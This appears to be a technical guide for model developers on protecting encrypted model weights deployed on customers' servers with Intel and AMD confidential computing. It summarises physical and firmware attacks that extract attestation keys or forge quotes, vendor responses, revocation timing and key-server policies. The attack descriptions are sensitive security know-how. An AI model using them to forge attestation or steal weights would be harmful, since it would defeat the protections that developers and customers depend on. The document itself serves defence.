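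In a second case, Intel correctly marked machines as out of date, but the vendor of PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs on PCs, accepted them anyway, presumably because many customers could not update. The researchers could extract the keys that protected the discs.

A model developer is in a similar position to Secret Network, since every customer's machine holds the same weights. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend separate encryption keys to limit the damage from one compromised machine. That helps when machines hold different secrets, but a thief who obtains the weights from one customer has the whole model. Van Schaik and colleagues also suggest admitting only known clients, which fits this case better because fewer machines can then exploit the delay.

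Many of the survey's figures concern consumer PCs and an attestation system that Intel has since replaced, and operators can now install many TDX module fixes without a new BIOS. AMD's dates for StackWarp are more recent but much narrower in scope. AMD released the standalone microcode on 14 July 2025 and delivered the corresponding firmware package to server makers 52 days after that date for Milan and 154 days after it for Genoa. Those delays came before any server maker had started work on its own BIOS.

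In Google's review, Swidowski and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the TDX flaws against customers of Google's confidential VMs. Google operates those machines itself, so this finding doesn't cover servers that customers own, where they could have studied the flaws without Google's knowledge.

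## What happens when the owner of a server extracts its attestation key?

The owner can forge attestation reports that pass every check until the vendor revokes the key's certificate. Intel revoked one such certificate in November 2025, within two weeks of the public disclosure of the TEE.fail attack. The researchers had published forged reports, so Intel knew which certificate to revoke. A customer who extracted a key to steal a model would keep it secret, and neither the vendor nor the model's developer would have an obvious way to find out.

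The danger is greatest when the model runs on the customer's premises, because the customer can open the server at any time, with nobody from the developer there to notice.

### What four physical attacks exposed

Researchers published four attacks in 2025 and 2026 that require physical access to the server. The first two affect servers with DDR4 memory, and the other two affect those with the newer DDR5.

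- WireTap (September 2025, DDR4) exposed the attestation key of an Intel SGX server, which allowed the researchers to forge quotes.
- Battering RAM (2025, DDR4) exposed data that SGX was protecting and, according to The Hacker News, also compromised AMD's SEV-SNP.
- TEE.fail (October 2025, DDR5) exposed the PCK, the platform key that vouches for the key signing each quote, on fully updated Intel servers, as well as secrets inside AMD confidential VMs.
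- DDRop (September 2026, DDR5) exposed the memory of TDX VMs and allowed the researchers to falsify the software measurement in a TDX quote.

With a stolen Intel key, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, ran GPU workloads that passed Nvidia's attestation without any TEE protection.

But the owner may not need to forge anything. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, the blockchain from the SGX.Fail study, without using the PCK they had extracted. They took a private key from the network's enclave and used it to obtain the shared master key. For a model developer, the equivalent loss would be the model's decryption key. The customer's attestation report would be accurate, and revoking a certificate afterwards would not make the key secret again.

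DDRop makes a server sign a quote containing a false measurement with its genuine attestation key, so the key doesn't need to be extracted. A customer could then start an altered VM and pass it off as the developer's image. Intel could stop this by revoking the server's certificate, but it would first have to learn that the quotes were false.

### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

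Intel and AMD say their TEEs were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel says it disclosed these limits in a 2021 paper and therefore does not plan to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number security teams use to track a vulnerability.

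The TEE.fail attack extended the problem to current servers. Intel did not change its position in its 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, ruled out mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Both companies had already taken this position on the two DDR4 attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

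Intel and AMD acknowledged the DDRop findings and again placed the attack outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The article also describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited than on Intel's TDX. The researchers had told both companies in advance, but neither appears to have published its own bulletin on DDRop by early October 2026.

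In 2023, Cheng and colleagues described a TDX threat model that included attackers who probe the memory bus. Developers who relied on that description should use Intel's newer statements instead.

Recovery also depends on the vendors, because TCB recovery cannot help without a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. A vulnerable server can therefore keep the status UpToDate, and the researchers extracted keys from their own machines while the machines had that status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

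Intel does suggest one technical measure, the cryptographic integrity mode in its newer processors, which can give extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel lists the mode only for 5th-generation Xeon and for Xeon 6 with P-cores. Battering RAM affected the older 3rd-generation servers, whose owners would have to replace them to use the mode.

The mode would not protect the developer in the running example either. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mode stops attackers from reading or altering other people's VMs, but that they can still falsify the measurements of their own. The developer faces this case because the customer starts the VM.

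### Intel's advice to check who holds the machine

Intel also advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. It adds that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

An ordinary quote does not show where a server is. *Physical integrity* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that its TDX VMs use. Anyone can run the same firmware on a server at home, and nothing in the resulting quote distinguishes it from one made in Google's data centre.

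Intel is developing a way to add the missing information. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The statement contains the platform's identifier, which the verifier compares with the one in the attestation evidence. The owner or somebody who vouches for the owner signs it, so the developer has to decide whose signatures to accept. In spring 2026, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

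Bronk and colleagues write that, without a built-in channel for revoking these endorsements, only the expiry date limits how long an outdated one stays valid. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, so a server that its owner sold after one year could be endorsed under the old owner's name for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes, with renewal at events such as a TCB recovery.

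*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar system that also covers AMD chips. An organisation issues its own certificate for each chip it manages and publishes its own revocation list. If somebody compromises a machine, the organisation can withdraw that chip's certificate the same day. Sakurai argues that this is faster than waiting for the chip's vendor, which first needs a report and may then take time to act.

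Ownership statements help only if the developer trusts the owner. In the running example, the statement would correctly name the customer, whom the developer is worried about. It would be useful if an independent company hosted the server. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to prove properties of secret software, recommends this for its own service, arguing that no party with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the host and that a cloud provider is a natural neutral choice. But a developer who follows this advice no longer delivers the model to the customer's premises.

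### The researchers' reply

The researchers behind these attacks accept that the vendors excluded physical access, but object that people use the products as if the vendors had not. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let any computer with a trusted attestation status join, regardless of its location or owner. Operators of these networks often argued that a physical attack would require a laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000.

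Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, but De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that one short visit to the server is enough for DDRop. The attacker could be a technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or a government that compels access. The equipment costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

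These arguments matter most for cloud servers, where an attacker has to get into the building. The customer in the running example already has the physical access that the vendors exclude, for as long as it wants. The fall in cost also matters less to this developer, because a customer determined to steal a valuable model could probably have afforded $170,000.

According to *Physical integrity*, every affected network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network, for example, now lets servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft vouches for their location. Other servers must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

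Chuang and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of particular CPUs in places known to be secure, and giving secrets only to those. This would stop a stranger from using a stolen key to request the model, but not the customer, whose own server has to be on the list.

### An out-of-scope flaw that AMD fixed anyway

AMD sometimes fixes a flaw that it considers out of scope. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD-SB-3033), published on 11 August 2026, describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD says that the attack falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model but that it decided to provide extra protection. It credits Muyan Shen, who with Qin described how Milan derives its signing keys.

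AMD called both Shen's finding and TEE.fail out of scope for the same reason, but it released a mitigation only for Shen's finding, probably because firmware could address that flaw, whereas TEE.fail exploits the design of the memory encryption. Developers should therefore not skip a bulletin because the vendor calls the issue out of scope. AMD presents this update as an additional precaution, but when a developer's customer owns the server, the update fixes a flaw that the customer could exploit.

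AMD released the fix for Turin on 10 November 2025 and for Milan and Genoa in December. Server makers therefore had the fixes about eight to nine months before developers could read about the flaw, a longer gap than for any of the four sets of flaws dated in the previous section.

AMD tells developers to check for this fix by reading bit 5 of the platform information, a field of yes-or-no settings in the attestation report. For most of its other fixes, developers check for a minimum version number. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number in the fixed package, so a rule about that number would not detect the update.

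A bit in the platform information is weaker evidence than a version number. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as new firmware. In AMD's published description, the key does not depend on the platform information, so an attacker who had already run their own code on the Secure Processor could perhaps set the bit themselves. AMD does not discuss this possibility. Requiring both the bit and recent firmware versions would be prudent, such as the SNP versions that fixed Fabricked, which AMD released at about the same time.

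AMD's embedded EPYC processors received fixes between January and April 2026. The bulletin lists no platform bit for these processors, so a developer whose customer uses one has no documented way to confirm the update remotely.

### How Intel revoked the TEE.fail key

The TEE.fail researchers told Intel, AMD and Nvidia about their findings between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. They made the attack public on 28 October, and Intel published its announcement the same day.

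The researchers built a bot that used a genuine Intel attestation key to produce fake attestations, and they supplied a sample tool for checking the results. Anybody could therefore obtain a quote that looked valid but described a machine that did not exist.

Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. On its forum, Intel asked everyone running an SGX or TDX verifier to make sure their list dated from after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the disclosure. Intel serves the list through several versions of its online service, and each developer had to refresh it from the version their verifier used. With the new list, a quote from the bot should fail verification whether it claimed to come from SGX or TDX, because both depend on the same PCK certificate.

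The new list had no effect on a verifier that had not downloaded it. Intel warned that the researchers' sample tool came with a copy of the old list and would keep accepting the fake quotes.

| Revocation list in use | What happens to a quote from the bot |
|---|---|
| Downloaded after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November | It fails |
| Downloaded an hour before that time and kept as long as allowed | It passes until about 9 December |
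| The old copy supplied with the researchers' tool | It keeps passing |
| An old copy in a verifier that ignores expiry dates | It keeps passing |

Intel's lists can stay in use for 30 days, which explains the second row. A developer in that position would have accepted the fake quotes for about six weeks after the disclosure while following all of Intel's rules.

If the key server accepted the revocation list from the host's local cache, the customer could supply an older copy that had not yet expired and still had a valid Intel signature. The developer should therefore download the list rather than rely on the host's copy.

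### Why the revocation worked

Intel could act because the forgeries were public. A quote normally comes with the PCK certificate needed to verify it, and that certificate has a serial number. Intel could get a quote from the bot, read the serial number and add it to the revocation list.

Revoking the researchers' key did not prevent the same attack on other servers. Somebody who repeated it would extract a key with a different certificate, which would still be valid.

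The 12 days are probably close to the best case. Intel had known about the research for months, the researchers were cooperating, and the evidence was available to anyone who asked. Intel has not said when it learned which key the researchers held, so part of that time may have been spent preparing the new list.

### Why a thief who keeps quiet would escape

Suppose the customer in the running example extracts its server's PCK and tells nobody. The customer uses the key to forge one quote with the measurement of the developer's VM image and sends the quote to the developer's key server. The key server finds a valid certificate chain, an UpToDate status and the right measurement, so it releases the model's decryption key.

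Only the customer and the developer have seen that quote. If the developer runs Intel's verification library on its own machine, Intel never receives a copy. If the developer used a service such as Intel's Trust Authority, the service would receive a copy, but the quote would pass its checks. Intel would have no reason to revoke the certificate, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

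The thief in this example needs to succeed only once. A customer who has decrypted the weights can throw the stolen key away, and revoking it later would have no effect on that customer. Somebody who cheats a blockchain network must keep using the forged identity to keep profiting, which gives others more chances to notice. Even there, Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, which handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, could profit without detection.

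Intel invites anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine attestation key to report it to its product security team. It has not said what evidence it needs or how quickly it would act. The developer might become suspicious if the weights appeared on the internet, or if the same platform seemed to be running in two places at once. Leaked weights would not show which customer had leaked them. Even if the developer knew which customer it was, the leak would not prove that the customer had extracted a key.

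A stolen PCK can also stop working even if no one reports the theft. Because the PCK changes with the platform's firmware, a strict verifier will reject the old key after a TCB recovery that requires newer microcode.

This protection has gaps because not every recovery changes the PCK. Suppose somebody stole a key in September 2025 from a 5th-generation Xeon server with all the updates for recovery 20. For these processors, recovery 21 requires only a newer TDX module. The module's version is in the quote, which the thief writes, so the thief can enter module 1.5.24. Under Intel's published requirements, the forged quote should still have passed the early track once recovery 21 began, more than four months after the theft.

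Even when a recovery retires the stolen key, the server's owner can install the update and extract the new key, because the update does not fix the underlying weakness. The recovery mainly protects against thieves who no longer have the machine.

### Can an owner restore a platform after its key leaks?

An honest owner's key may also have leaked. Soon after the disclosure, Elod asked on Intel's SGX forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, what recovery procedure Intel supports, what its exact steps are, how long it takes, and whether combining it with a physical audit and a lock would let an owner be sure the key was safe. Elod worried that an attacker could have extracted the key months or years before the server was installed, for example from a second-hand CPU, and could use it later.

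Nobody had replied by late November 2025, and Intel does not appear to have published an official answer since. The closest thing is the SGX factory reset described in Intel's guide to attestation on multi-processor servers. Intel presents the reset as a way to reuse a server and does not mention leaked keys. The procedure is as follows.

1. The owner chooses the factory reset in the BIOS settings, which deletes the stored platform keys.
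2. When the server restarts, its processors generate new random platform keys. Intel treats the result as a new platform instance.
3. The owner registers the new instance with Intel. Intel checks the certificate of each processor and refuses to register the platform if it has revoked any of them.
4. Intel issues PCK certificates for the new instance, and the owner downloads them.

The owner can do the reset at any time, because it does not need a TCB recovery, and it gives the server a PCK unrelated to the old one. Sakurai recommends a reset when an organisation first deploys a machine, which would deal with Elod's second-hand CPU. The owner should lock up the server before resetting it, because a key created after that is safe for as long as the lock holds. This assumes that the attacker has taken only the platform's keys, and not the permanent secret inside each processor that protects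 them. Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting that secret.

Before the reset, the owner has to move any data that SGX enclaves have stored or lose access to it, because the enclaves encrypt it with keys that depend on the platform keys. Any developer who approved the old platform by its identifier will also have to approve the new one.

Resetting the server does not cancel the old certificate. Whoever has the old PCK can keep forging quotes for the old platform instance until Intel revokes the certificate. *Physical integrity* points out that the reset changes the platform's identifier, so the old key would no longer match a current ownership endorsement. This helps only if the verifier checks endorsements. An owner who suspects a leak should therefore reset the server and ask Intel to revoke the old certificate.

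A dishonest owner can use the same procedure. If Intel revoked the PCK certificate of the customer in the running example, the customer could reset the server, register the same processors as a new platform, receive a clean certificate and extract the new key in the same way. Intel can prevent this by revoking the certificates of the processors themselves, which its registration service checks in step 3. The forum notice of November 2025 mentions only the PCK revocation list, so it is unclear whether Intel also blocked the processors in the researchers' server.

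A factory reset would not help against DDRop, because the attacker can falsify the measurement whichever key the server uses to sign. The reset is also specific to Intel, because the owner of an AMD chip cannot replace the chip's root seed.

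## What can be done when the secret behind the keys leaks?

Once the root seed of an AMD chip has leaked, no update can make that chip's reports trustworthy again, because the chip keeps the same seed for life and anyone with a copy can compute every signing key it will ever use. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that an attacker could extract the seed from Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD decided that the finding needed no action. Nobody can tell which Milan chips have leaked their seeds, so developers can only be sure of avoiding them by refusing every Milan chip.

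### What the extraction exposed

Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction on an EPYC 7413 processor and published working code. The attacker has to control the host, including the firmware stored on its motherboard, and an administrator can do this remotely. The customer in the running example owns the server, so it has this control from the start.

Each chip has its own seed, so a customer who extracts one can forge only reports that appear to come from that chip. The customer can put anything in the rest of the report, including the measurement of the developer's VM image, the newest firmware versions and any platform setting. The developer therefore can't detect the forgery by checking bit 5 of the platform information, which AMD recommends for another of Shen's findings, or the list of active mitigations in newer reports.

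A leaked seed probably also exposes stored data. AMD lets a confidential VM encrypt data with a key that depends on the chip's signing key, and someone with the seed should be able to compute that encryption key. A developer might use this feature to keep the model's decryption key on the server's disk, so that the VM can restart without contacting the key server. On Milan, the customer could then recover the model's key without forging a report.

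In a cloud, the damage could spread beyond one chip. A cloud provider's machines can share a signing key called the VLEK. According to Shen and Qin, AMD relies on the VCEK to protect the VLEK on its way to each machine. Somebody with the root seed of one machine could therefore probably read the VLEK and forge reports for the provider's other machines. Shen and Qin do not report trying this.

### Why a higher minimum version no longer helps

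In the earlier toy example, requiring version 3 shut out an attacker who had stolen the value for version 2. An attacker who steals the toy chip's root seed, 123, can work out the value for version 3 with one round of the calculation. If the developer then requires version 4, the attacker already has the value for it, which is 123 itself.

On a real Milan chip, the chain starts at version 255. AMD's fix for Fabricked raised Milan's SNP number to 0x1D, or 29 in decimal. If AMD released version 30 and the developer required it, honest customers would have to update their servers, but a forger would only have to stop hashing one round earlier.

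AMD's certificate service refuses requests above the latest version number for each component, so a forger could not claim an arbitrarily high version such as 200. But AMD issues certificates before it releases a version, so a forger could claim a new version before any honest customer could install it. A key server could treat an unreleased version as a sign of forgery, although a careful forger would claim the version that everybody else runs.

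A developer who accepts Milan servers should still keep raising the minimum version, because doing so stops customers who have put off an update and have not extracted the seed.

### AMD's answer and the researchers' reply

The extraction has two steps. The first, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, lets an attacker run code on the AMD Secure Processor. The second uses that access to obtain the root seed. They reported the steps separately, and according to their paper, AMD responded as follows.

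- **6 January 2026:** Shen and Qin report the first step.
- **30 January:** AMD, which had planned to publish on 24 February, asks for a delay until 12 May because the first step also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation processors.
- **8 April:** Shen and Qin report the extraction of the root seed.
- **29 April:** AMD replies that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket".
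- **12 May:** AMD publishes a security brief, AMD-SB-3045, on the first step.

In its brief, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says the attack is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The brief does not mention the root seed. AMD's reasoning about the second step is public only because Shen and Qin printed AMD's reply. AMD argued that the extraction depends on the first step, that the first step exploits a flaw it had already disclosed, and that the researchers had confirmed this dependency.

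AMD is right about the dependency. Shen and Qin have not shown that anyone can extract the seed while the chip runs current firmware. An honest operator who keeps the server updated and controls who can change its firmware faces little risk from outsiders. AMD also treats the owner as the potential victim when it advises Threadripper PRO owners to prevent unauthorised changes to the boot flash.

The argument fails when the operator is the attacker. Shen and Qin point out that Milan's permanent boot code has no rollback protection, so an operator can load firmware from before the 2021 fix. The operator can then extract the seed, reinstall the current release and present an ordinary, up-to-date server. AMD dismisses attacks that need physical access, but it cannot dismiss this one, because SEV-SNP's threat model treats the host's firmware as hostile.

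AMD also overlooks how the 2021 fix works. Shen and Qin accept that MilanPI 1.0.0.3 dealt with the first step for SEV-SNP users, but only because of the versioned keys. A Milan chip could still load the old firmware after 2021, but it could not sign a report as if it were running the new firmware, so a developer who set a minimum version would notice. Anyone who has the root seed can sign as any version, so the fix AMD cited when it dismissed the second step does not protect against that step.

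AMD may have done nothing because the remedies that Shen and Qin propose would require new chips. They suggest stronger hardware protection for the stored seed, and signing keys that depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number. With such signing keys, however, a chip could no longer produce the keys of its older firmware versions, and AMD could not issue several firmware releases under one version number.

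AMD could still have warned developers that a valid Milan report no longer proves which firmware the server runs, but it does not appear to have done so. It also does not appear to have disputed that the extraction works. Asad and colleagues, who had no part in the research, treat the extraction as a real case of a broken trust anchor, but note that AMD patched the first step.

### No later fix from AMD

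AMD thanked Shen again in its August 2026 bulletin, AMD-SB-3033, but that bulletin is probably not a response to the seed extraction. AMD does not mention the root seed in it, and dates the Milan fix to 2 December 2025, five weeks before Shen and Qin reported even the first step.

No cloud provider appears to have commented publicly on the extraction. Microsoft did respond to RMPocalypse, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025 and that could let a malicious host fake SEV-SNP attestation. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft said on the day of AMD's announcement that it was preparing updates for its Azure confidential computing machines. AMD had already sent server makers patches for that flaw, but cloud providers have no patch to install for a leaked seed.

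### Earlier extractions of AMD's keys

Researchers have extracted AMD's attestation keys before, and faced a similar dispute over old firmware. Buhren, Werling and Seifert describe the case in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, their 2019 paper on Naples, the first EPYC generation. AMD had already fixed the flaws they used, but Naples chips would still load older firmware that AMD had signed. The researchers gave AMD the extracted keys so that it could revoke the certificates.

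One stolen Naples key endangered VMs on other machines. SEV let a host move a VM to another AMD machine after checking the destination's certificates. An attacker with a key from any chip could pose as a genuine destination and receive the VM's memory, even from a fully updated host.

AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the root key that Naples chips use to check firmware and make the chips accept a different one, which would have blocked every older firmware release. But the researchers found that the VM's owner could not check that a chip had switched to the new key, and that an attestation key stolen before the switch would remain valid for the life of the chip.

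They proposed signing keys that depend on the firmware version, an approach AMD later took in SEV-SNP. They also suggested that AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws, but AMD's 2025 specification does not describe AMD doing this.

Milan may have a mechanism like the one AMD described for Naples. Shen and Qin's map of the chip's permanent settings includes entries for revoking public keys, though they do not discuss using them as a remedy. If AMD could use these settings to block old firmware, doing so would protect honest owners against a later intruder. But an owner who wanted the seed would not install the update, and seeds that had already leaked would still work.

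The attack in the second paper, *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), required physical access to a chip. It worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the designs behind the first three EPYC generations, and exposed their endorsement keys. An attacker could use a key extracted from one machine to attack another without physical access to it. Shen and Qin note that the attack could also expose Milan's root seed.

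An owner with the right equipment could therefore have forged Milan reports for any firmware version nearly five years before the software attack became public. For the customer in the running example, the 2026 finding made an existing attack cheaper and easier. The finding matters more in a cloud, where an administrator could now extract a seed without entering the data centre.

### Four remedies compared

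| Remedy | Who can do it | Whom it hurts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke Milan's intermediate key, the ASK | AMD | Every Milan owner, at verifiers that check AMD's list | Verifiers that skip the list, and reports signed with a VLEK |
| Refuse listed chips | The developer, for its own key server | The owners of those chips | Every leak that nobody has reported |
| Refuse all Milan chips | The developer, for its own key server | Every customer with a Milan server | Attacks on newer generations |
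| Replace the hardware | The customer, perhaps with the vendor's help | Whoever pays | Old chips that remain in use elsewhere |

Revoking and replacing the intermediate key, the ASK, would not change the signing keys, because each chip would still derive them from the same seed. If AMD certified every Milan chip again, the forgers would get new certificates too. To exclude them, AMD would have to know which chips' seeds had been extracted, and extraction leaves no record that AMD could consult.

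Revocation would therefore work only if AMD left the whole Milan generation without certificates. That would end attestation for companies that run its servers honestly and mainly fear outside intruders. AMD would also have to revoke the ASVK, its intermediate key for VLEKs.

No chip vendor appears to have revoked a whole product line because of a leaked secret. AMD could not repair the flaws found in its Naples chips, and a published paper called SEV useless on them against an untrusted cloud provider, but there is no public sign that AMD revoked the chips' intermediate key. The nearest comparison is Intel's end-of-servicing rule, under which an old processor loses its good attestation status. Intel sets end-of-servicing dates as part of a product's normal life, so the rule does not show how Intel would respond to a leak.

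**Refusing listed chips.** A developer's own list of blocked chips works against a leaked seed as it does against a stolen VCEK, but in both cases it covers only the leaks the developer knows about.

The opposite policy is to accept only chips that somebody has approved. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes such a workaround for the earlier attack. The cloud provider checks each attestation against its own list of trusted keys. Buhren confirmed that the workaround was effective, but said it did not mitigate the attack itself and required the customer to trust the provider. Payapilly, who proposed the workaround, contacted AMD and got no response, and AMD later declined to comment to TechRadar.

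As with a stolen PCK, a list of approved chips would keep out strangers but not the customer in the running example, because that customer's own chip has to be on the list.

A developer can refuse a whole processor generation without AMD's help. Each AMD product line has its own root key, so a developer whose key server stores AMD's root certificates can delete the one for Milan. This is safer than checking the processor model in the report, because a forger can write a false model but cannot make a Milan key's certificate lead to Genoa's root. Deleting the root certificate also blocks VLEKs on Milan machines, because their certificates lead to the same root.

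The burden falls on the developer's customers, most of whom have probably never tried to extract a seed. A customer with only Milan servers would lose access to the model at the next restart, or whenever the VM next needed a key. The policy also doesn't protect against physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop on newer servers.

The developer could apply this policy partially, by refusing Milan on customers' premises but accepting it from a cloud company that it trusts to control its own administrators. It could also refuse new Milan customers immediately and give existing ones a deadline to move. Until then, an existing customer could still extract its chip's seed and take the model.

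Replacing one Milan processor with another would not help, because Shen and Qin trace the weaknesses to permanent parts of the chip. The customer would need a newer generation of processor. Genoa and Turin use a different socket, so the customer would have to buy a new server too. AMD does not appear to have offered replacements.

The old processor can also stay in circulation after it is replaced. If the customer sells it, the buyer cannot tell whether anyone has extracted its seed. A former owner who kept a copy of the seed could still sign reports in the chip's name from anywhere and use them with any key server that accepts them. Replacing a customer's server therefore protects the developer only if the developer's key server also stops accepting the old chip.

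## What can a model developer do itself, and what must it leave to the vendor?

A developer decides which machines receive its model's decryption key, and it can set stricter rules for this than the chip vendor does. It can refuse old firmware, stale revocation data, unknown chips or a whole product line, and it can make running machines attest again. It must leave it to the vendor to certify a new key for a chip or repair the firmware. The developer also can't find out which chips have leaked their keys, and often the vendor can't either.

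### Cutting off a model that is already running

A revocation has no effect on a running model until the machine next attests, so a customer whose VM contacts the key server only at startup can keep the model running for months by not restarting the VM.

The developer can shorten the wait by giving the VM a lease. In the running example, the VM could renew its lease every six hours and erase the weights after 72 hours without a renewal. Each renewal is a complete attestation with a fresh nonce, so the key server applies the revocation data and minimum versions it has at that time. The lease is part of the software that the CPU measures, so the VM would fail attestation if a customer removed the lease.

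Short network faults do no harm. But the customer controls the network and can block every renewal, so the developer has to assume a hostile customer can use the full 72 hours. The VM also needs a clock that the host can't slow down. One of the flaws in AMD-SB-3007 could give a VM a wrong reading of the processor's clock, and a customer on old firmware might have used it to extend a lease.

A lease restricts only the developer's own software. A customer who obtained the model's key with a forged report can run any software, and later revocation can't recover weights the customer has already copied. The lease helps when a machine was sound at its last attestation but a new disclosure has since made it unsafe. If the developer encrypts each new model with a different key, it can also decide again each time whether to release the key.

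### How long a compromised machine keeps its access

The exposure window is the longest time for which a compromised machine can keep its access to the model. It is the sum of four delays:

- the time until somebody discovers the leak
- the time the vendor then takes to publish a revocation
- the age that the verifier's cached data can reach before it downloads the revocation
- the interval between attestations

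The last two are worst cases. If revocations happen at random times between downloads and between attestations, the average delay from each is half the maximum.

The table works through a public leak and a silent one, in days. For the public leak, it assumes that researchers publish forged reports on the day they disclose the attack, and that the vendor takes 12 days to revoke the certificate, as Intel did in November 2025. For the silent leak, it assumes that the developer becomes suspicious after an arbitrary 180 days. It again allows the vendor 12 days, which is optimistic because the developer would first have to convince the vendor of the leak. The loose settings are a revocation list kept for the 30 days Intel allows and one attestation a month. The strict settings shorten both intervals to one day.

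| | Public leak, loose | Public leak, strict | Silent leak, loose | Silent leak, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Vendor's revocation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cached data | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Next attestation | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Exposure window | 72 | 14 | 252 | 194 |

Strict settings shorten the window by 58 days in both cases, or by four-fifths for the public leak and less than a quarter for the silent one.

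After a public leak, a developer can also block the affected platform without waiting for the vendor. Anyone could get a forged quote from the TEE.fail researchers' bot, so a developer could have read the platform's identity from one and blocked it on the day of disclosure. With daily attestation, the developer would then have stopped trusting that platform within about a day. On AMD hardware, such a block may be the only way to end trust in a single chip.

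In the silent case, a thief who wants one model needs only one attestation, so the window measures how long the thief can come back for later models. A TCB recovery can end the window early even if nobody has noticed the theft. If a recovery that changes the platform's key began on day 90 and the developer enforced it immediately, a thief without access to the server would lose access to later models by about day 92 under the strict settings.

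The easiest way for the developer to shorten the discovery time is to check its own logs. Each request to the key server includes an identifier for the chip, so the developer can notice one chip attesting from two places at once, or a customer requesting the key far more often than its restarts would explain. The logs would not reveal a careful thief who made a single request that looked like an ordinary restart.

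### Rules for the key server

Developers can avoid the default 12-month delay in Intel's data by requesting the early track or by using Intel's Trust Authority service. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, that service applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it.

The early track also gives earlier warning that a processor is nearing the end of servicing. Intel adds the code INTEL-DOC-10000 to a processor's data at the first recovery after general updates end. A developer who watches for this code can advise the customer to plan a replacement before the processor stops passing attestation, although the code doesn't show whether the customer is paying for extended servicing.

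**Grace periods and advisories.** Intel suggests that a policy check the status, then the date of the machine's version level, then the list of advisories. A developer who copies Intel's sample policies needs to take some care.

The sample with a seven-month grace period accepts a machine if its status is good or if its version level has a recent date, whatever its status. That may be harmless in Trust Authority, whose documentation lists no Revoked status. In a verifier that can return Revoked, the same logic would accept a revoked platform with a recent date, so the developer should reject revoked platforms before applying the grace period.

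When a recovery requires no changes to a platform, Intel certifies its existing version level again under the new date, so the customer doesn't lose time over a fix it didn't need.

The developer can list the advisories it refuses, but then a new advisory passes until somebody adds it. It can instead list the ones it accepts, so that a new advisory blocks every affected customer until somebody reviews it. Listing accepted advisories is safer for valuable weights, but somebody has to be available on the day Intel publishes a new one. Neither list works when the verifier leaves an advisory out of its results, as Intel's library did for about a year.

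**A developer can set its own minimum versions.** AMD and Nvidia customers need to, because neither vendor marks a version as out of date. Minimums are also useful on Intel machines, because Intel doesn't have to run a TCB recovery for every fix. Swidowski and colleagues write that a recovery can follow a fix, depending on its severity and other factors. Intel announced no recovery for the TDX module flaws it disclosed in August 2026, but the quote includes the module's version number, so a developer can still set a minimum.

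This mostly takes staff time, because somebody has to read three vendors' bulletins and work out the right minimum for each processor and GPU model. A developer can spare honest customers a sudden refusal by setting two dates for each fix, one when the key server starts to warn them and a later one when it starts to refuse them. The developer should also be able to make exceptions by hand, because a 45-day grace period would have run out six weeks before Intel's scheduled correction of its data error in 2025.

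The key server can refuse to use a revocation list more than a day old, even though Intel lets verifiers keep one for 30 days. However, a vendor outage of more than a day would then stop all key releases. The developer also has to make sure that its cache downloads new data. In the "lazy" mode of Intel's caching software, the cache requests a platform's certificates from Intel when it doesn't already have them, so a request to the cache doesn't guarantee a fresh download.

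The developer can keep a list of enrolled chips. This keeps out strangers with stolen keys, though not a customer who attacks its own server, and it lets the developer see which customer made each request. The developer has to update the list whenever a customer replaces a processor or resets an Intel platform, so a processor that fails on a weekend may require work from the developer as well as the customer.

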